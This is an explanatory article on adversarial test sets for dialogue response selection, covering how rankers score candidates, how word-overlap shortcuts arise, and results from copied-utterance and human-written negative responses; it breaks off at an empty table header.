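# Adversarial Test Sets for Dialogue Response Selection

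## How a retrieval-based dialogue system chooses a response, and how the choice is scored

Response selection is the task of picking, from a list of candidates, the response that best continues a conversation. It is the core of retrieval-based dialogue systems, chatbots that reply with something a person has already written instead of composing a new utterance. In *Multi-hop Selector Network for Multi-turn Response Selection in Retrieval-based Chatbots*, Yuan, Lv and colleagues (2019) give Alibaba's shopping assistant AliMe Assist and Microsoft's XiaoIce as commercial examples, and say the advantage of the approach is that its replies are fluent and informative. An adversarial test set for response selection contains conversations in which some of the wrong candidates look right, for instance because they repeat the conversation's words or stay on its topic. Researchers build such sets because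 models often choose badly on them even when they do well on ordinary tests.

### The task

Suppose Dana tells Lee that her laptop has not started since she spilled coffee on it. Lee asks, "Did you dry it before you turned it on?" Dana answers that she pressed the power button right away. These three utterances are the context, and the system has to choose Lee's next one from four candidates. An imaginary model has given each candidate a score between 0 and 1.

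| | Candidate | Right or wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Then unplug it and let it dry for two days before you try again. | Right | 0.84 |
| B | Did you dry it before you turned it on? | Wrong: repeats Lee's question | 0.91 |
| C | I take my coffee without sugar. | Wrong: shares a word with the context | 0.35 |
| D | The last train leaves at ten. | Wrong: comes from an unrelated conversation | 0.02 |

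The system answers with the top-scoring candidate, so Dana gets the same question twice. Candidate D is a random negative, a wrong response drawn at random from another conversation. B and C are adversarial candidates, which are just as wrong but resemble the context. The model correctly rejects D but wrongly selects B.

### From a database to one answer

Real databases hold far more than four utterances, so many systems choose in two steps. A retriever quickly searches the whole database for a short list of candidates, and a ranker then scores each one more carefully. *Sequential Matching Network* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2016) describes one version. Its retriever takes the last utterance, adds five keywords from the earlier ones (words that are frequent in this context and rare in the whole index), and submits the result to a search engine. The ranker scores the search results against the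 full context.

Chen and Wang (2020), in *Sequential Neural Networks for Noetic End-to-End Response Selection*, describe a research competition in which one task was to find the next utterance among 120,000 sentences. Running their best model on all of them would have taken too much computation, so a faster model first cut the pool to 100. The best model, which compares context and candidate word by word, then reranked those.

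A ranker cannot pick a correct response that the retriever missed. Wu and colleagues retrieved ten candidates for each of 1,000 conversations, and only 667 of the lists contained a correct response. Because the retriever searches for utterances that resemble the context, the wrong candidates it returns tend to resemble the context too. Han, Lee and colleagues (2021) argue in *An Evaluation Dataset and Strategy for Building Robust Multi-turn Response Selection Model* that, for this reason, a deployed system meets adversarial candidates almost every time it answers, even though no one planted them.

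### Bi-encoders and cross-encoders

Since about 2019, most rankers have started from BERT or a similar language model pre-trained on general text such as Wikipedia and books. Researchers then fine-tune the model on conversations. *Poly-encoders* (Humeau, Shuster and colleagues, 2019) compares two common ways to arrange this.

A bi-encoder turns the context into one vector, $y_c$, and the candidate into another, $y_r$, without either computation seeing the other text. The score is their dot product:

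$$s(c, r) = y_c \cdot y_r$$

Because a candidate's vector does not depend on the context, the system can compute the vectors for its database once and store them. When a new message arrives, the system encodes the context and takes the dot products of the context vector with the stored vectors.

A cross-encoder processes the two texts together. Its input is a single sequence: a start marker, the utterances of the context one after another, a separator, the candidate, and a closing separator. Every word of the candidate can interact with every word of the context at every layer of the network. Whang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Do Response Selection Models Really Know What's Next?*, take the vector $x$ that the network produces at the start marker and reduce it to a score:

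$$g(c, r) = \sigma(w^\top x + b)$$

Here $w$ and $b$ are learned parameters, and the sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The score can be read as the model's probability that the candidate is the next utterance.

The cross-encoder is slower than the bi-encoder because it has to run the whole network again for every pair of context and candidate. On a single graphics processor, Humeau and colleagues timed the bi-encoder at 19 milliseconds for 1,000 candidates and the cross-encoder at 2.6 seconds. For 100,000 candidates, the bi-encoder took 22 milliseconds and the cross-encoder an estimated 266 seconds. But the cross-encoder was more accurate. When both models started from the same BERT weights, it ranked the right response first in 84.8% of cases on a test with 20 candidates, compared with 81.7% for the bi-encoder. Their own design, the poly-encoder, reached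 up to 83.7%. It stores candidate vectors like a bi-encoder but lets each candidate weight several vectors of the context.

These differences make the bi-encoder suited to retrieval and the cross-encoder suited to ranking a short list. The BERT models that Whang and colleagues and Han and colleagues tested adversarially are cross-encoders, so they fail even though they already use the slower, more thorough method of processing the context and response together.

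### Where the training pairs come from

Training such a model requires no manual labeling. Lowe, Pow and colleagues (2015) set the pattern in *The Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus* with triples of context, response and flag. They cut a recorded conversation in two, treat everything before the cut as the context, and use the utterance that came next as the positive response, with flag 1. For the negative response, with flag 0, they draw an utterance at random from elsewhere in the data. In their training set, every utterance from the third onward serves as a positive once, so a conversation of ten utterances yields eight positives. *Enhancing Dialogue Systems with Discourse-Level Understanding Using Deep Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2025) still builds its triples this way, from the same corpus.

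The flag records where a response came from, which doesn't always show whether it fits the context. "Thanks, that worked", taken from another conversation, could fit many contexts and still be flagged 0. Across a million pairs, though, such errors should mostly average out.

A cross-encoder can learn from these triples one pair at a time, as a yes/no question. Whang and colleagues use binary cross-entropy, which for a pair with flag $y$ and score $g$ is

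$$-\left[\,y \log g + (1-y)\log(1-g)\,\right]$$

With the natural logarithm, the imaginary model's score of 0.84 for the right response A gives a loss of 0.17, and its score of 0.02 for the random negative D gives a loss of 0.02. Its score of 0.91 for B, the repeated question, would give a loss of 2.41, and an error of that size would sharply lower B's score at the next update. But this would happen only if B were among the training negatives, and a random draw from a million conversations almost never produces it. A model can therefore reach a very low training loss by favouring candidates that share words with the context.

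Bi-encoders usually learn from a list of responses instead of single pairs. Humeau and colleagues process several hundred contexts at once and, for each one, use the correct responses to all the others as random negatives. The loss is low when the true response scores higher than the negatives. Increasing the number of negatives from 31 to 511 raised the share of correct top choices on their validation data from 81.0% to 83.3%.

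### Scoring the choice

Three measures are common in the literature. R_n@k, or recall at k, is the share of contexts in which the correct response is among the model's top k of n candidates. P@1, or precision at one, is the share of contexts in which the top candidate is a correct response. Mean reciprocal rank is the average, over all contexts, of 1 divided by the rank of the first correct response.

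In Dana's conversation, the model ranks the candidates B, A, C, D, so the right response, A, comes second. That gives R_4@1 = 0, R_4@2 = 1, P@1 = 0 and a reciprocal rank of 1/2. If the test had a second conversation and the model ranked the right response first in it, the averages would be R_4@1 = 50%, R_4@2 = 100%, P@1 = 50% and a mean reciprocal rank of 0.75. Reciprocal rank gives half credit when the right response comes second, although the user of a real system sees only the top candidate.

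R_n@1 and P@1 are equal when each list has exactly one correct response. They differ when a list has several, because recall is the fraction of the correct responses that appear in the top k. Wu and colleagues point out that with three correct responses, even a perfect model cannot score above 0.33 on R_10@1. On their data, their best model by P@1 scored 39.7% on that measure and 23.3% on R_10@1, with the same top choices. P@1 is therefore the safer measure for such a test.

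A score is hard to interpret without its chance level, the score that picking at random would get. When one of n candidates is right, chance on R_n@k is k/n, so chance on R_n@1 is 10% with ten candidates and 50% with two. Chance on mean reciprocal rank is about 0.29 with ten candidates and 0.75 with two, so a score of 0.6 is below chance with two candidates. If m of the n candidates are right, a random pick is right with probability m/n. One of Han and colleagues' tests has 4.4 right responses in ten on average, so chance on P@1 is 44%. Chance on R_10@1 stays at 10% however many responses are right, because each right response has a one-in-ten probability of being ranked first.

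The number of candidates alone can change a score substantially. When Lowe and colleagues tested one neural network on their corpus, it ranked the correct response first 87.8% of the time with two candidates and 60.4% of the time with ten. A model that scores 40% on a two-candidate test is below the 50% expected by chance, which means that something about the wrong responses makes the model more likely to choose them.

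### The standard benchmarks

Four corpora account for most published results.

- Ubuntu, from Lowe and colleagues, contains almost a million two-person conversations from technical-support chat rooms, and its usual test list has one right response and nine random negatives.
- Douban, from Wu and colleagues, comes from a Chinese social network, and three people judged each of the ten retrieved candidates per context, finding 1.18 right ones on average.
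- E-commerce, which Zhang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Multi-turn Conversation with Deep Utterance Aggregation*, introduced, holds conversations between customers and service staff on the Chinese shopping platform Taobao, with one right response to nine wrong ones that a search engine supplied.
- PersonaChat, which *Personalizing Dialogue Agents* (2018) introduced, consists of 162,064 utterances by paired crowdworkers who each played an assigned character, and a competition built on it, ConvAI2, used 19 random negatives per list.

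The Ubuntu and ConvAI2 tests have the same make-up as the training data, with random negatives as the wrong candidates. In this sense, an in-domain test consists of held-out conversations from the training corpora, paired with random negatives. Results on Ubuntu rose quickly, from the 60.4% R_10@1 that Lowe and colleagues reported in 2015 to the 87.5% that Whang and colleagues had reached by 2020.

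Because Douban's wrong candidates came from a search engine, it gave an early hint of the errors such figures could hide. In one of its conversations, a speaker refuses to buy a pair of running shoes because they are fake, and the other asks whether that is the only reason. Wu and colleagues' model gave a high score to a reply in which the first speaker says the shoes are not fake after all and only their date of manufacture is a worry. The reply is on topic and uses relevant words, but it contradicts what the same speaker has just said.

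### What "adversarial" means here

In 2015, Lowe and colleagues proposed replacing the random false responses with ones similar to the true response, so that a system could no longer do well by naively picking the reply with the most words in common with the context. Adversarial tests use a version of this idea, in which some or all of the wrong candidates are designed to look right.

In adversarial test sets for response selection, every model gets the same wrong candidates, fixed in advance, or at least candidates made by the same recipe. Whang and colleagues replace one of the negatives with an utterance from the context, as with candidate B above, without using any model's scores. Han and colleagues had people write the wrong responses. They chose the kinds of error from the log of a working service, so past failures guided the design, but nobody tuned individual responses against the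 models under test. Elsewhere in machine learning, "adversarial" often has a stronger meaning, in which an attacker repeatedly adjusts an input against one particular model's outputs until that model fails.

Testing every model on the same candidates makes their scores comparable, which attacks tailored to each model would not. But a good score shows only that a model chose correctly among those candidates. A search aimed at that model might still find others that lead it to choose wrongly.

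In 2017, Robin Jia and Percy Liang published adversarial test examples for reading comprehension, the task of answering questions about a passage. Yuan and colleagues and Whang and colleagues both say this work inspired their dialogue experiments.

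## Word overlap as a shortcut, and tests that copy words from the conversation

A random negative usually comes from a conversation about something else, so it shares little with the context beyond words such as "the" and "you". The right response comes from the same conversation as the context, so it tends to mention some of the same things. A model can therefore tell the two apart in most training pairs by checking how closely the candidate resembles the context. This check is a shortcut because it relies on a surface feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but doesn't make a response right.

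In *PNEG*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2022) measured how similar responses were to their context in DailyDialog++, a collection of everyday English conversations. They used Sentence-BERT, a model that turns sentences into vectors that are closer together when the sentences are similar in meaning. Randomly chosen wrong responses had an average similarity of 0.078 (standard deviation 0.09), and right responses 0.256 (standard deviation 0.17). If both sets of scores followed a normal curve, the right response would be more similar to the context in roughly 82% of random pairings. Wrong responses that people had written to resemble the context averaged 0.242, so similarity would barely help distinguish them from right responses.

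Counting words is enough to exploit the difference. TF-IDF, an old formula from search engines, scores a candidate by the words it shares with the context and gives rare words more weight. It doesn't use the flags on the training pairs. Yuan and colleagues list an R_10@1 of 41.0% for TF-IDF on Ubuntu, where the wrong candidates are random negatives. That is about four times the chance level and slightly better than an early neural network that trained on the flags, which got 40.3%.

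On E-commerce, where a search engine supplied the wrong candidates, TF-IDF scores only 15.9%, while the same type of network scores 32.5%. On Douban, whose candidates also came from a search engine, TF-IDF scores 9.6% and the network 11.8%, both close to the 10% expected by chance. These corpora also differ from Ubuntu in language and subject, so the differences in scores may not be due to the candidates alone. Still, the results fit the idea that counting shared words works well only when the wrong candidates share few words with the conversation.

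### Jaccard similarity

Han and colleagues measure overlap with Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words that two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in the two texts together. If $C$ is the set of words in the context and $R$ the set of words in the response, then

$$J(C,R)=\frac{|C\cap R|}{|C\cup R|}$$

The result is 0 when the texts have no word in common and 1 when they use exactly the same words.

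Here is Dana's full conversation about the wet laptop. Dana: "My laptop has not started since I spilled coffee on it." Lee: "Did you dry it before you turned it on?" Dana: "No, I pressed the power button right away." This context has 23 distinct words.

| | Candidate | Distinct words | Shared with the context | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Then unplug it and let it dry for two days before you try again. (right) | 13 | 4 | 4/32 = 0.125 |
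| B | Did you dry it before you turned it on? (copied utterance) | 7 | 7 | 7/23 = 0.304 |
| C | I take my coffee without sugar. (wrong, shares words) | 6 | 3 | 3/26 = 0.115 |
| D | The last train leaves at ten. (random negative) | 6 | 1 | 1/28 = 0.036 |

A ranker that used only Jaccard similarity would put A above D, so it would get a training pair right if D were the negative. On the full list, it would rank B, the repeated question, first.

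A copied utterance has an advantage by construction. If the context has $n$ distinct words and the response has $r$, of which $s$ are shared, then

$$J=\frac{s}{n+r-s}$$

This grows with $s$, which cannot be larger than $r$. A copied utterance always has $s=r$, so it scores $r/n$, the highest score possible for a response with the same number of distinct words. The score still depends on length, so a one-word utterance copied from a 23-word context would get only 0.04.

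Word overlap can also favor the wrong response in any single conversation. Han and colleagues compute overlap a second time against the last utterance alone, because that utterance usually matters most for the reply. Dana's last utterance shares no words with the right response A, but it shares "the" with the random negative D, so D scores 0.077 and A scores 0. A model can still learn to rely on overlap if it favors the right response on average over the training data.

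Some overlap is legitimate evidence, because people reuse each other's words. In *The Oracle Has Spoken*, Chen, Babkin and colleagues (2025) measured how much the reference responses in three datasets for training chat assistants overlap with their prompts. They took the longest series of tokens (words or pieces of words) that occurs in the same order in both texts, and divided its length by the length of the response. The average was 15.3% in Dolly, 8.7% in Open Assistant and 6.4% in ShareGPT. This scale differs from Jaccard similarity. Counted in whole words, response A would score 4/14, or 29%, and the copied utterance 100%.

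Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned Pythia, a family of open language models, on the same data. Responses from the smallest model they used overlapped with the Dolly prompts by 1.0% before fine-tuning and 14.2% afterwards, close to the level of the reference responses. They consider some overlap a necessary sign that a speaker is acknowledging what the other has said. Their figures show that good responses reuse words, but they did not measure random responses, so it is unclear how well overlap separates good responses from bad ones. Even so, a ranker that ignored shared words would lose useful information.

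### A coupon instead of an answer

Yuan and colleagues open their paper with a conversation from the E-commerce corpus in which word overlap leads two models to choose the wrong reply. A customer asks a shop about discounts, hears that prices are already lower than before, and then asks for a cheaper price on some nuts. The shop points to coupons on its homepage. The customer then brings up nut clips, and the shop agrees to include some. The last utterance is "How many clips will you give?"

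The right response is "One clip for every package." The wrong candidate is "OK, we will give you a coupons worth $1." The two models are SMN, the sequential matching network of Wu and colleagues, and DAM, a deep attention matching network from 2018.

| Candidate | SMN | DAM |
|---|---|---|
| One clip for every package (right) | 0.832 | 0.854 |
| A coupon worth $1 (wrong) | 0.925 | 0.947 |

Both models score the coupon reply higher, by 0.093 each. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the number of words the reply shares with the context. Such models compare the candidate with every utterance and combine the results, so matches with earlier parts of the conversation add up. The coupon reply would have been relevant up to the sixth utterance, but then the topic changed.

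The word counts in the English translation support this. The context has 39 distinct words. The coupon reply has nine, five of which also appear in the context ("we", "will", "give", "you" and "coupons"), so its Jaccard similarity to the context is 5/43, or 0.12. The right response shares no words with the context, or one if "clip" and "clips" count as the same word, which would make its similarity 0.02. The models read Chinese, so these counts are only an illustration. Yuan and colleagues picked the conversation to make a point, so it shows that the error happens but not how often.

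### Appending context words to every candidate

To find out how sensitive such models are, Yuan and colleagues altered the Ubuntu test set but not the training data. They made three new test sets by appending one, two or three words, sampled at random from the context, to every candidate. They ran five models on these sets: SMN, DAM, the deep utterance aggregation model (DUA) of Zhang and colleagues, a multi-representation fusion network from 2019 (MRFN), and their own multi-hop selector network (MSN). MSN tries to find the utterances relevant to the end of the conversation and discards the others before matching.

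| Model | R_10@1, original test | One word added | Two words added | Three words added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMN | 72.6% | 66.2% | 63.8% | 57.1% |
| DUA | 75.2% | 64.0% | 58.0% | 52.7% |
| DAM | 76.7% | 67.5% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| MRFN | 78.6% | 65.4% | 65.1% | 58.2% |
| MSN | 80.0% | 70.7% | 66.2% | 64.6% |

Adding a single stray word lowers scores by between 6 and 13 percentage points, and adding three lowers them by between 15 and 23. It also changes the order of the models. SMN has the lowest score on the original test but scores higher than both DUA and MRFN when one word is added. The right response often drops only slightly in the ranking. With three words added, SMN still places it in the top two in 75.0% of cases, compared with 84.7% on the original test.

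It is less clear that these falls measure reliance on overlap. The test adds words to the right response as well, so no wrong candidate is designed to overlap more than the right one. Appending a context word that the candidate lacks raises its Jaccard similarity, because it adds one shared word without changing the total number of distinct words. If we append "laptop", "coffee" and "button" to two of the candidates in Dana's conversation, the right response A rises from 4/32 to 7/32, or 0.219, and the random negative D from 1/28 to 4/28, or 0.143. The ratio of A's similarity to D's falls from 3.5 to 1.5, but a ranker that used Jaccard similarity alone would still choose A.

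So the weaker contrast in overlap may explain part of the drop in performance. Another cause may be that every candidate now ends in words that do not belong there, a pattern absent from the training data. Appending words from unrelated conversations would help separate these explanations, but Yuan and colleagues did not include this control in their adversarial experiments. They conclude that the models are very sensitive to small amounts of noise, and the test supports that.

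For the four older models, Yuan and colleagues took the scores on the original test from the published papers and ran the released code only on the altered tests. The drops in score for these models therefore include any difference between the published results and what the code would produce on the original test.

They also say the results show that filtering the context makes a model more robust. MSN does have the highest score in every column, but it already scores highest before any words are added. Adding three words lowers its score by 15.4 points, compared with 15.5 for SMN, and adding one word lowers it by 9.3 points, compared with 6.4 for SMN. I think MSN is a better model but about as fragile as SMN, although it is more robust than the other three when three words are added.

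### Copying a whole utterance

Whang and colleagues designed a test that leaves the right response unchanged. They trained models on the usual Ubuntu data, then replaced one of the nine random negatives for each test context with a random utterance from that context. The utterance also stayed in the context, since a model might need it to find the right response. Each list had one right response, one copied utterance and eight random negatives, so the chance level remained 10%.

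In one example, a student asks for advice on next semester's courses. BERT gave the correct response a score of 0.813 and an utterance copied from earlier in the conversation 0.993.

Scores on the whole test fell as follows. The plus sign marks models that were pre-trained further on text from the corpus before fine-tuning. ELECTRA is a language model that, unlike BERT, was pre-trained to detect words that a smaller network had replaced.

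| Model | R_10@1, original | R_10@1, with copied utterance | Mean reciprocal rank, original | Mean reciprocal rank, with copied utterance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 82.0% | 19.9% | 0.887 | 0.561 |
| BERT+ | 86.2% | 20.3% | 0.915 | 0.573 |
| ELECTRA | 82.6% | 30.4% | 0.890 | 0.614 |
| ELECTRA+ | 86.1% | 32.9% | 0.914 | 0.636 |

The average fell from 84.2% to 25.9%. Whang and colleagues call this a 58% decrease, meaning 58 percentage points. The relative decrease is 69%.

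Only one candidate changed, and a cross-encoder scores each candidate separately, so the right response and the eight remaining negatives kept their scores. If BERT had ranked the right response first and no longer did, the copied utterance must have outscored it. This happened in at least 62.1% of all contexts (82.0 minus 19.9), or about three quarters of those BERT had originally got right.

The mean reciprocal rank also shows that BERT usually ranked the right response just behind the copy. If the right response had been second every time it was not first, the value would have been 0.199 + 0.801/2, or 0.600, and the actual value was 0.561. A user of the system would have received the wrong reply four times out of five, but this measure alone could make BERT's performance look fairly good, since chance is about 0.29.

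Extra pre-training on the corpus raised BERT's score by 4.2 points on the original test but by only 0.4 on the adversarial one, where the list of candidates includes an utterance copied from the conversation. ELECTRA without the extra pre-training scored 82.6% on the original test, compared with 86.2% for BERT with it (BERT+), but beat BERT+ by 10 points on the adversarial test. Whang and colleagues offer two possible reasons, though they ran no experiment to decide between them. One is that BERT's pre-training included a task of judging whether one passage follows another. The wrong passages in that task come from other documents, so a model can do well by recognising the topic, as it can with random negatives. The other is that ELECTRA's pre-training task teaches it to represent the context better.

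They also report that these models tended to get worse on the adversarial test as training went on, which would be expected if fine-tuning on random negatives was teaching them the shortcut. Models that also trained on the auxiliary tasks they propose as a remedy tended to improve.

The test has two limits. A copied utterance shares both words and meaning with the context, so we cannot tell from the result which of the two raised its score. Whang and colleagues refer to semantic relatedness, while Han and colleagues use word overlap as a stand-in for keywords and topic together. Repeating an utterance can also be reasonable, as with a second "ok" or "thanks", and Whang and colleagues describe no check for such cases. Some of the errors may therefore be harmless, but this is unlikely to explain a fall of 62 points.

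### The same idea on PersonaChat

Ubuntu conversations are full of technical terms, which could make word overlap an unusually strong cue there. PersonaChat is a useful second case because it consists of small talk between crowdworkers playing characters. Lee and colleagues built an adversarial version of the PersonaChat test with six candidates per context, one of them copied from the context. A cross-encoder trained only on random negatives ranked the right response first in 81.5% of cases on the ordinary test and 31.6% on the adversarial one, where chance is 16.7%.

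A year earlier, Gupta, Tsvetkov and Bigham (2021), in *Synthesizing Adversarial Negative Responses for Robust Response Ranking and Evaluation*, had reported a much smaller fall on a very similar test, from 96.3% to 90.5%. Both groups followed Whang and colleagues in copying an utterance from the context and put the sentences describing the speaker's character before the conversation, but their set-ups differ in several other ways.

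| | Lee and colleagues | Gupta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates per context | 6 | 10 |
| Chance level | 16.7% | 10% |
| Training contexts | 8,938 | 17,876 |
| Model | Cross-encoder built on a pre-trained language model | BERT cross-encoder with markers for who is speaking and extra pre-training on the dataset |
| Training task | Give the right response the highest score in a list | Judge each pair of context and response separately |
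| Right response first, random negatives only | 81.5% | 96.3% |
| Right response first, with copied utterance | 31.6% | 90.5% |

The results are far apart even on the ordinary test, where Gupta and colleagues score higher despite the longer list. No experiment isolates each of these differences, so we can't tell which of them matters.

Another reason for caution is that the figures Gupta and colleagues report cannot all be correct as printed. They give mean reciprocal ranks of 0.914 and 0.820 alongside R_10@1 scores of 96.3% and 90.5%. With one right response per list, a context in which that response ranks first scores 1 on both measures. Any other context scores 0 on R_10@1 but at least 1/10 on reciprocal rank. The mean reciprocal rank can therefore never be lower than R_10@1, yet it is lower on both tests.

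Swapping the two columns does not solve the problem. R_10@1 on the ordinary test would then be 91.4% and the mean reciprocal rank 0.963. But the remaining 8.6% of contexts could each have a reciprocal rank of at most 1/2, so the mean could not exceed 0.957. The reported results for BERT and ELECTRA on DailyDialog++ also show mean reciprocal ranks below the share of correct first choices.

If the reported numbers are right, the copied utterance still raised the error rate from 3.7% to 9.5%. But I would not treat these numbers as strong evidence that a BERT ranker can resist copied utterances, at least until someone reproduces them.

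### What copying leaves untested

A copied utterance is wrong because someone has already said it. A system can reject it without understanding the conversation, by discarding every candidate that appears word for word in the context. With this filter, BERT would score at least 82.0% on the test of Whang and colleagues, since only the right response and eight of the original random negatives would be left. The filter would occasionally discard a correct response that repeats an earlier one, such as a second "thanks", but it would make BERT appear to have solved the problem.

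Han and colleagues make a similar criticism of the earlier tests, which only generate adversarial responses automatically, by copying words from the context. In their own test set, repetition is one of seven types of error, along with others such as negation, tense and confusion over who did what to whom.

Errors of this kind are easy to make from the right response in Dana's conversation. "Then don't unplug it, and let it dry for two days before you try again" reverses part of the advice. "Then you unplugged it and let it dry for two days before you tried again" describes something that never happened. "Then I will unplug it and let it dry for two days before I try again" has Lee looking after a laptop that is on Dana's desk. Their Jaccard similarities to the context are 0.121, 0.125 and 0.121, compared with 0.125 for the right response. None of the three repeats an earlier utterance, so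 the filter would let them all through. A model that rejects every copied utterance in the Ubuntu test could still choose any of them.

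## Wrong responses written by people to stay on topic

Two datasets from 2020, DailyDialog++ and MuTual, contain thousands of responses written by people that reuse words from the conversation but make no sense as replies. A filter for repeated utterances can miss them because they are new sentences. In DailyDialog++, a model has to decide whether a single response fits its context. In MuTual, which comes from English listening exams, it has to pick the one response out of four that agrees with what the speakers have said.

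### How annotators wrote DailyDialog++

Sai and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining*, started from an existing collection of everyday English conversations. They wanted to improve automatic evaluation, in which a program scores a chatbot's replies instead of a person. Like rankers, these programs usually train on one right response per context and several random negatives, so they can learn the same shortcut.

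Annotators wrote several right responses for each context, then wrote wrong ones. For each wrong response, they used words from the context, or words related to it, in a sentence that does not work as a reply. Other annotators validated the results.

In one conversation, a speaker claims to be able to do 30 push-ups a minute, and the other speaker says that is impossible. A correct response is "Start your timer, here we go." One adversarial response is "Push up the window and look out for a minute", which reuses "push", "up" and "minute" with a different meaning. In another adversarial response, the speaker wonders whether the request was for 40 squats, which are on the same topic but were never mentioned.

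The set has five adversarial responses for each of 11,429 contexts, or 57,145 in total. Lee and colleagues found these responses almost as similar to their contexts as the right ones. The set was still in use in 2025, when *DRE* divided it into 9,259 contexts for training, 1,028 for validation and 1,142 for testing. Each context has five right responses, five random negatives and five adversarial responses. *DRE* also covers PersonaChat and the TopicalChat corpus, which have no adversarial responses, so GPT-4 was used to write them.

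### Judging one response at a time

Sai and colleagues had their models score each response between 0 and 1 instead of choosing from a list. A score above 0.5 counts as accepting the response, and accuracy is the share of responses that the model correctly accepts or rejects. One test pairs the right responses with random negatives, and another pairs the same right responses with adversarial negatives. Both tests have equal numbers of right and wrong responses, so a model that guesses at random would get about 50%, and one that accepts everything would get exactly 50%.

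This accuracy measures something different from R_n@1. In the conversation about Dana's laptop, the imaginary model would accept the right response (0.84) and the repeated question (0.91) and reject the other two candidates, so three of its four decisions would be correct, for an accuracy of 75%. But Dana would get the repeated question, because it has the highest score. If that question had scored 0.80 instead, accuracy would still be 75%, and Dana would get the right response.

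The same data can also serve as a ranking test. Gupta and colleagues report both accuracy and ranking scores. Their ranking lists contain one right response and five wrong ones, so chance on R_6@1 is 16.7%. A score of 60% is therefore well above chance on R_6@1 but only slightly above it on accuracy.

Accuracy also combines two quantities that are easier to understand separately. If $a$ is the share of right responses that a model accepts and $f$ the share of wrong responses that it accepts, then with equal numbers of each

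$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{a+(1-f)}{2}, \qquad a-f = 2\times\text{accuracy}-1$$

The difference $a-f$ is how much more often the model accepts a right response than a wrong one. It is 0 for a model that guesses and 100 percentage points for a perfect one.

### What 727 million Reddit pairs taught the model

The main model of Sai and colleagues is DEB, a version of BERT for scoring responses. They started with ordinary BERT and pretrained it further on 727 million pairs of contexts and responses from Reddit, partly to predict whether a response comes next. For the experiment below, they then fine-tuned it on the right responses and random negatives in DailyDialog++, so its training included no adversarial responses.

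| Training so far | Accuracy, random negatives | Accuracy, adversarial responses | $a-f$, random | $a-f$, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | 72.65% | 58.10% | 45.3 points | 16.2 points |
| Plus Reddit pretraining | 84.16% | 59.82% | 68.3 points | 19.6 points |
| Plus fine-tuning on random negatives | 88.29% | 66.75% | 76.6 points | 33.5 points |

The Reddit data raised accuracy by 11.5 points on random negatives and by 1.7 points on adversarial responses. Even after training on hundreds of millions of real exchanges, the model's accuracy at telling a right response from a wrong one on the same topic was less than 10 points above chance.

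Pretraining on 727 million contexts takes its wrong responses from elsewhere in the data, probably because people can't write misleading replies to that many. Adding more of these responses gives a model more practice at recognizing a change of topic, but few of them are both on topic and wrong.

The experiment compares using none of the Reddit data with using all of it, so it doesn't show how accuracy would change with ten times as much. The result may also depend on the model. RUBER-Large, a larger version of RUBER, is about four points more accurate than the original on both tests. RUBER is an older scorer, from 2018, that does not use BERT.

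The gains from the final stage, fine-tuning, are harder to explain. This stage used only random negatives, yet it helped more on the adversarial test (6.9 points) than on the random one (4.1 points). That should not happen if random negatives taught only topic matching. Perhaps the model learned from seeing five different right responses to each context, or from seeing conversations in the style of the test. Fine-tuning may also have shifted the model's scores so that 0.5 was a better cutoff. Sai and colleagues do not separate these possibilities.

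They do offer a look inside the model before fine-tuning. DEB turns each pair of context and response into a vector, and they measured how tightly a set of these vectors $V$ clusters around its mean $\bar v$:

$$\text{conicity}(V)=\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v\in V}\cos(v,\bar v)$$

A value near 1 means the vectors point in almost the same direction. The average was 0.89 for the right responses to a context. Adding the random negatives lowered it to 0.59, but adding the adversarial responses lowered it only to 0.74. The pretrained model therefore represented adversarial responses as much more similar to right ones than random negatives were.

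Another of their tests also suggests that wrong responses are harder to reject when they stay on topic, although they ran it for a different purpose. They tested models trained on DailyDialog++ on three other corpora, with random negatives as the wrong responses. DEB scored 82.71% on Twitter conversations and 78.55% on PersonaChat, but only 62.74% on Holl-E, where every conversation is about movies. A random negative from Holl-E is also about movies, so its topic is less useful for identifying it as wrong. But people wrote the Holl-E responses by copying and changing text from a background document that DEB doesn't see, which could also explain the low score.

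### Most errors are wrong responses that the model accepts

Sai and colleagues report how many responses of each kind five models accepted after training without adversarial responses. BERT regressor and BERT+DNN are earlier scorers built on BERT.

| Model | Right responses accepted | Random negatives accepted | Adversarial responses accepted | Accuracy on the adversarial test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
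| BERT+DNN | 93.5% | 44.1% | 73.2% | 60.1% |
| BERT regressor | 75.4% | 28.5% | 40.2% | 67.6% |
| RUBER | 77.5% | 21.2% | 47.6% | 65.0% |
| RUBER-Large | 81.7% | 17.0% | 43.9% | 68.9% |
| DEB | 87.9% | 11.3% | 54.4% | 66.8% |

The first column applies to both tests because they use the same right responses. Any fall in accuracy between the tests therefore comes from the model accepting more wrong responses. Because wrong responses make up half of each test, a 43-point rise in the share that DEB accepts lowers its accuracy by only 21.5 points. On average, DEB accepts 4.4 of the five right responses in a context and 2.7 of the five adversarial ones.

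On the adversarial test, DEB made 3,790 errors, and 3,101 of them (82%) were wrong responses that it accepted. Accepted wrong responses were also most of the other models' errors, from 62% for BERT regressor to 92% for BERT+DNN. DEB and BERT+DNN accepted most of the adversarial responses, but the other three models rejected more than half. Sai and colleagues' claim that the models accept most of these responses therefore doesn't match their own counts for those three.

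The models' ranking also changes. DEB is almost six points ahead of the next model on random negatives but comes third on the adversarial test, behind RUBER-Large and BERT regressor. BERT regressor does well partly because it readily rejects responses, including a quarter of the right ones, which would be a serious fault in a system with only one or two good replies to choose from.

The counts also show that training made BERT better at accepting right responses and rejecting random negatives, but no better at rejecting adversarial responses. Plain BERT accepted just over 52% of the adversarial responses and, by the formula above, about 68% of the right responses and 23% of the random negatives. By the end of training, DEB accepted 54% of the adversarial responses, 88% of the right responses and 11% of the random negatives.

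Sai and colleagues also trained the models on adversarial responses, which raised their accuracy on the adversarial test.

### Reversed sentences and bare nouns

A model that relies on topic words should still accept a correct response when the rest of the sentence is badly damaged. Sai and colleagues tested this by altering correct responses and counting how many the models trained on random negatives still accepted.

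| Change to the right response | DEB | RUBER-Large | RUBER | BERT+DNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
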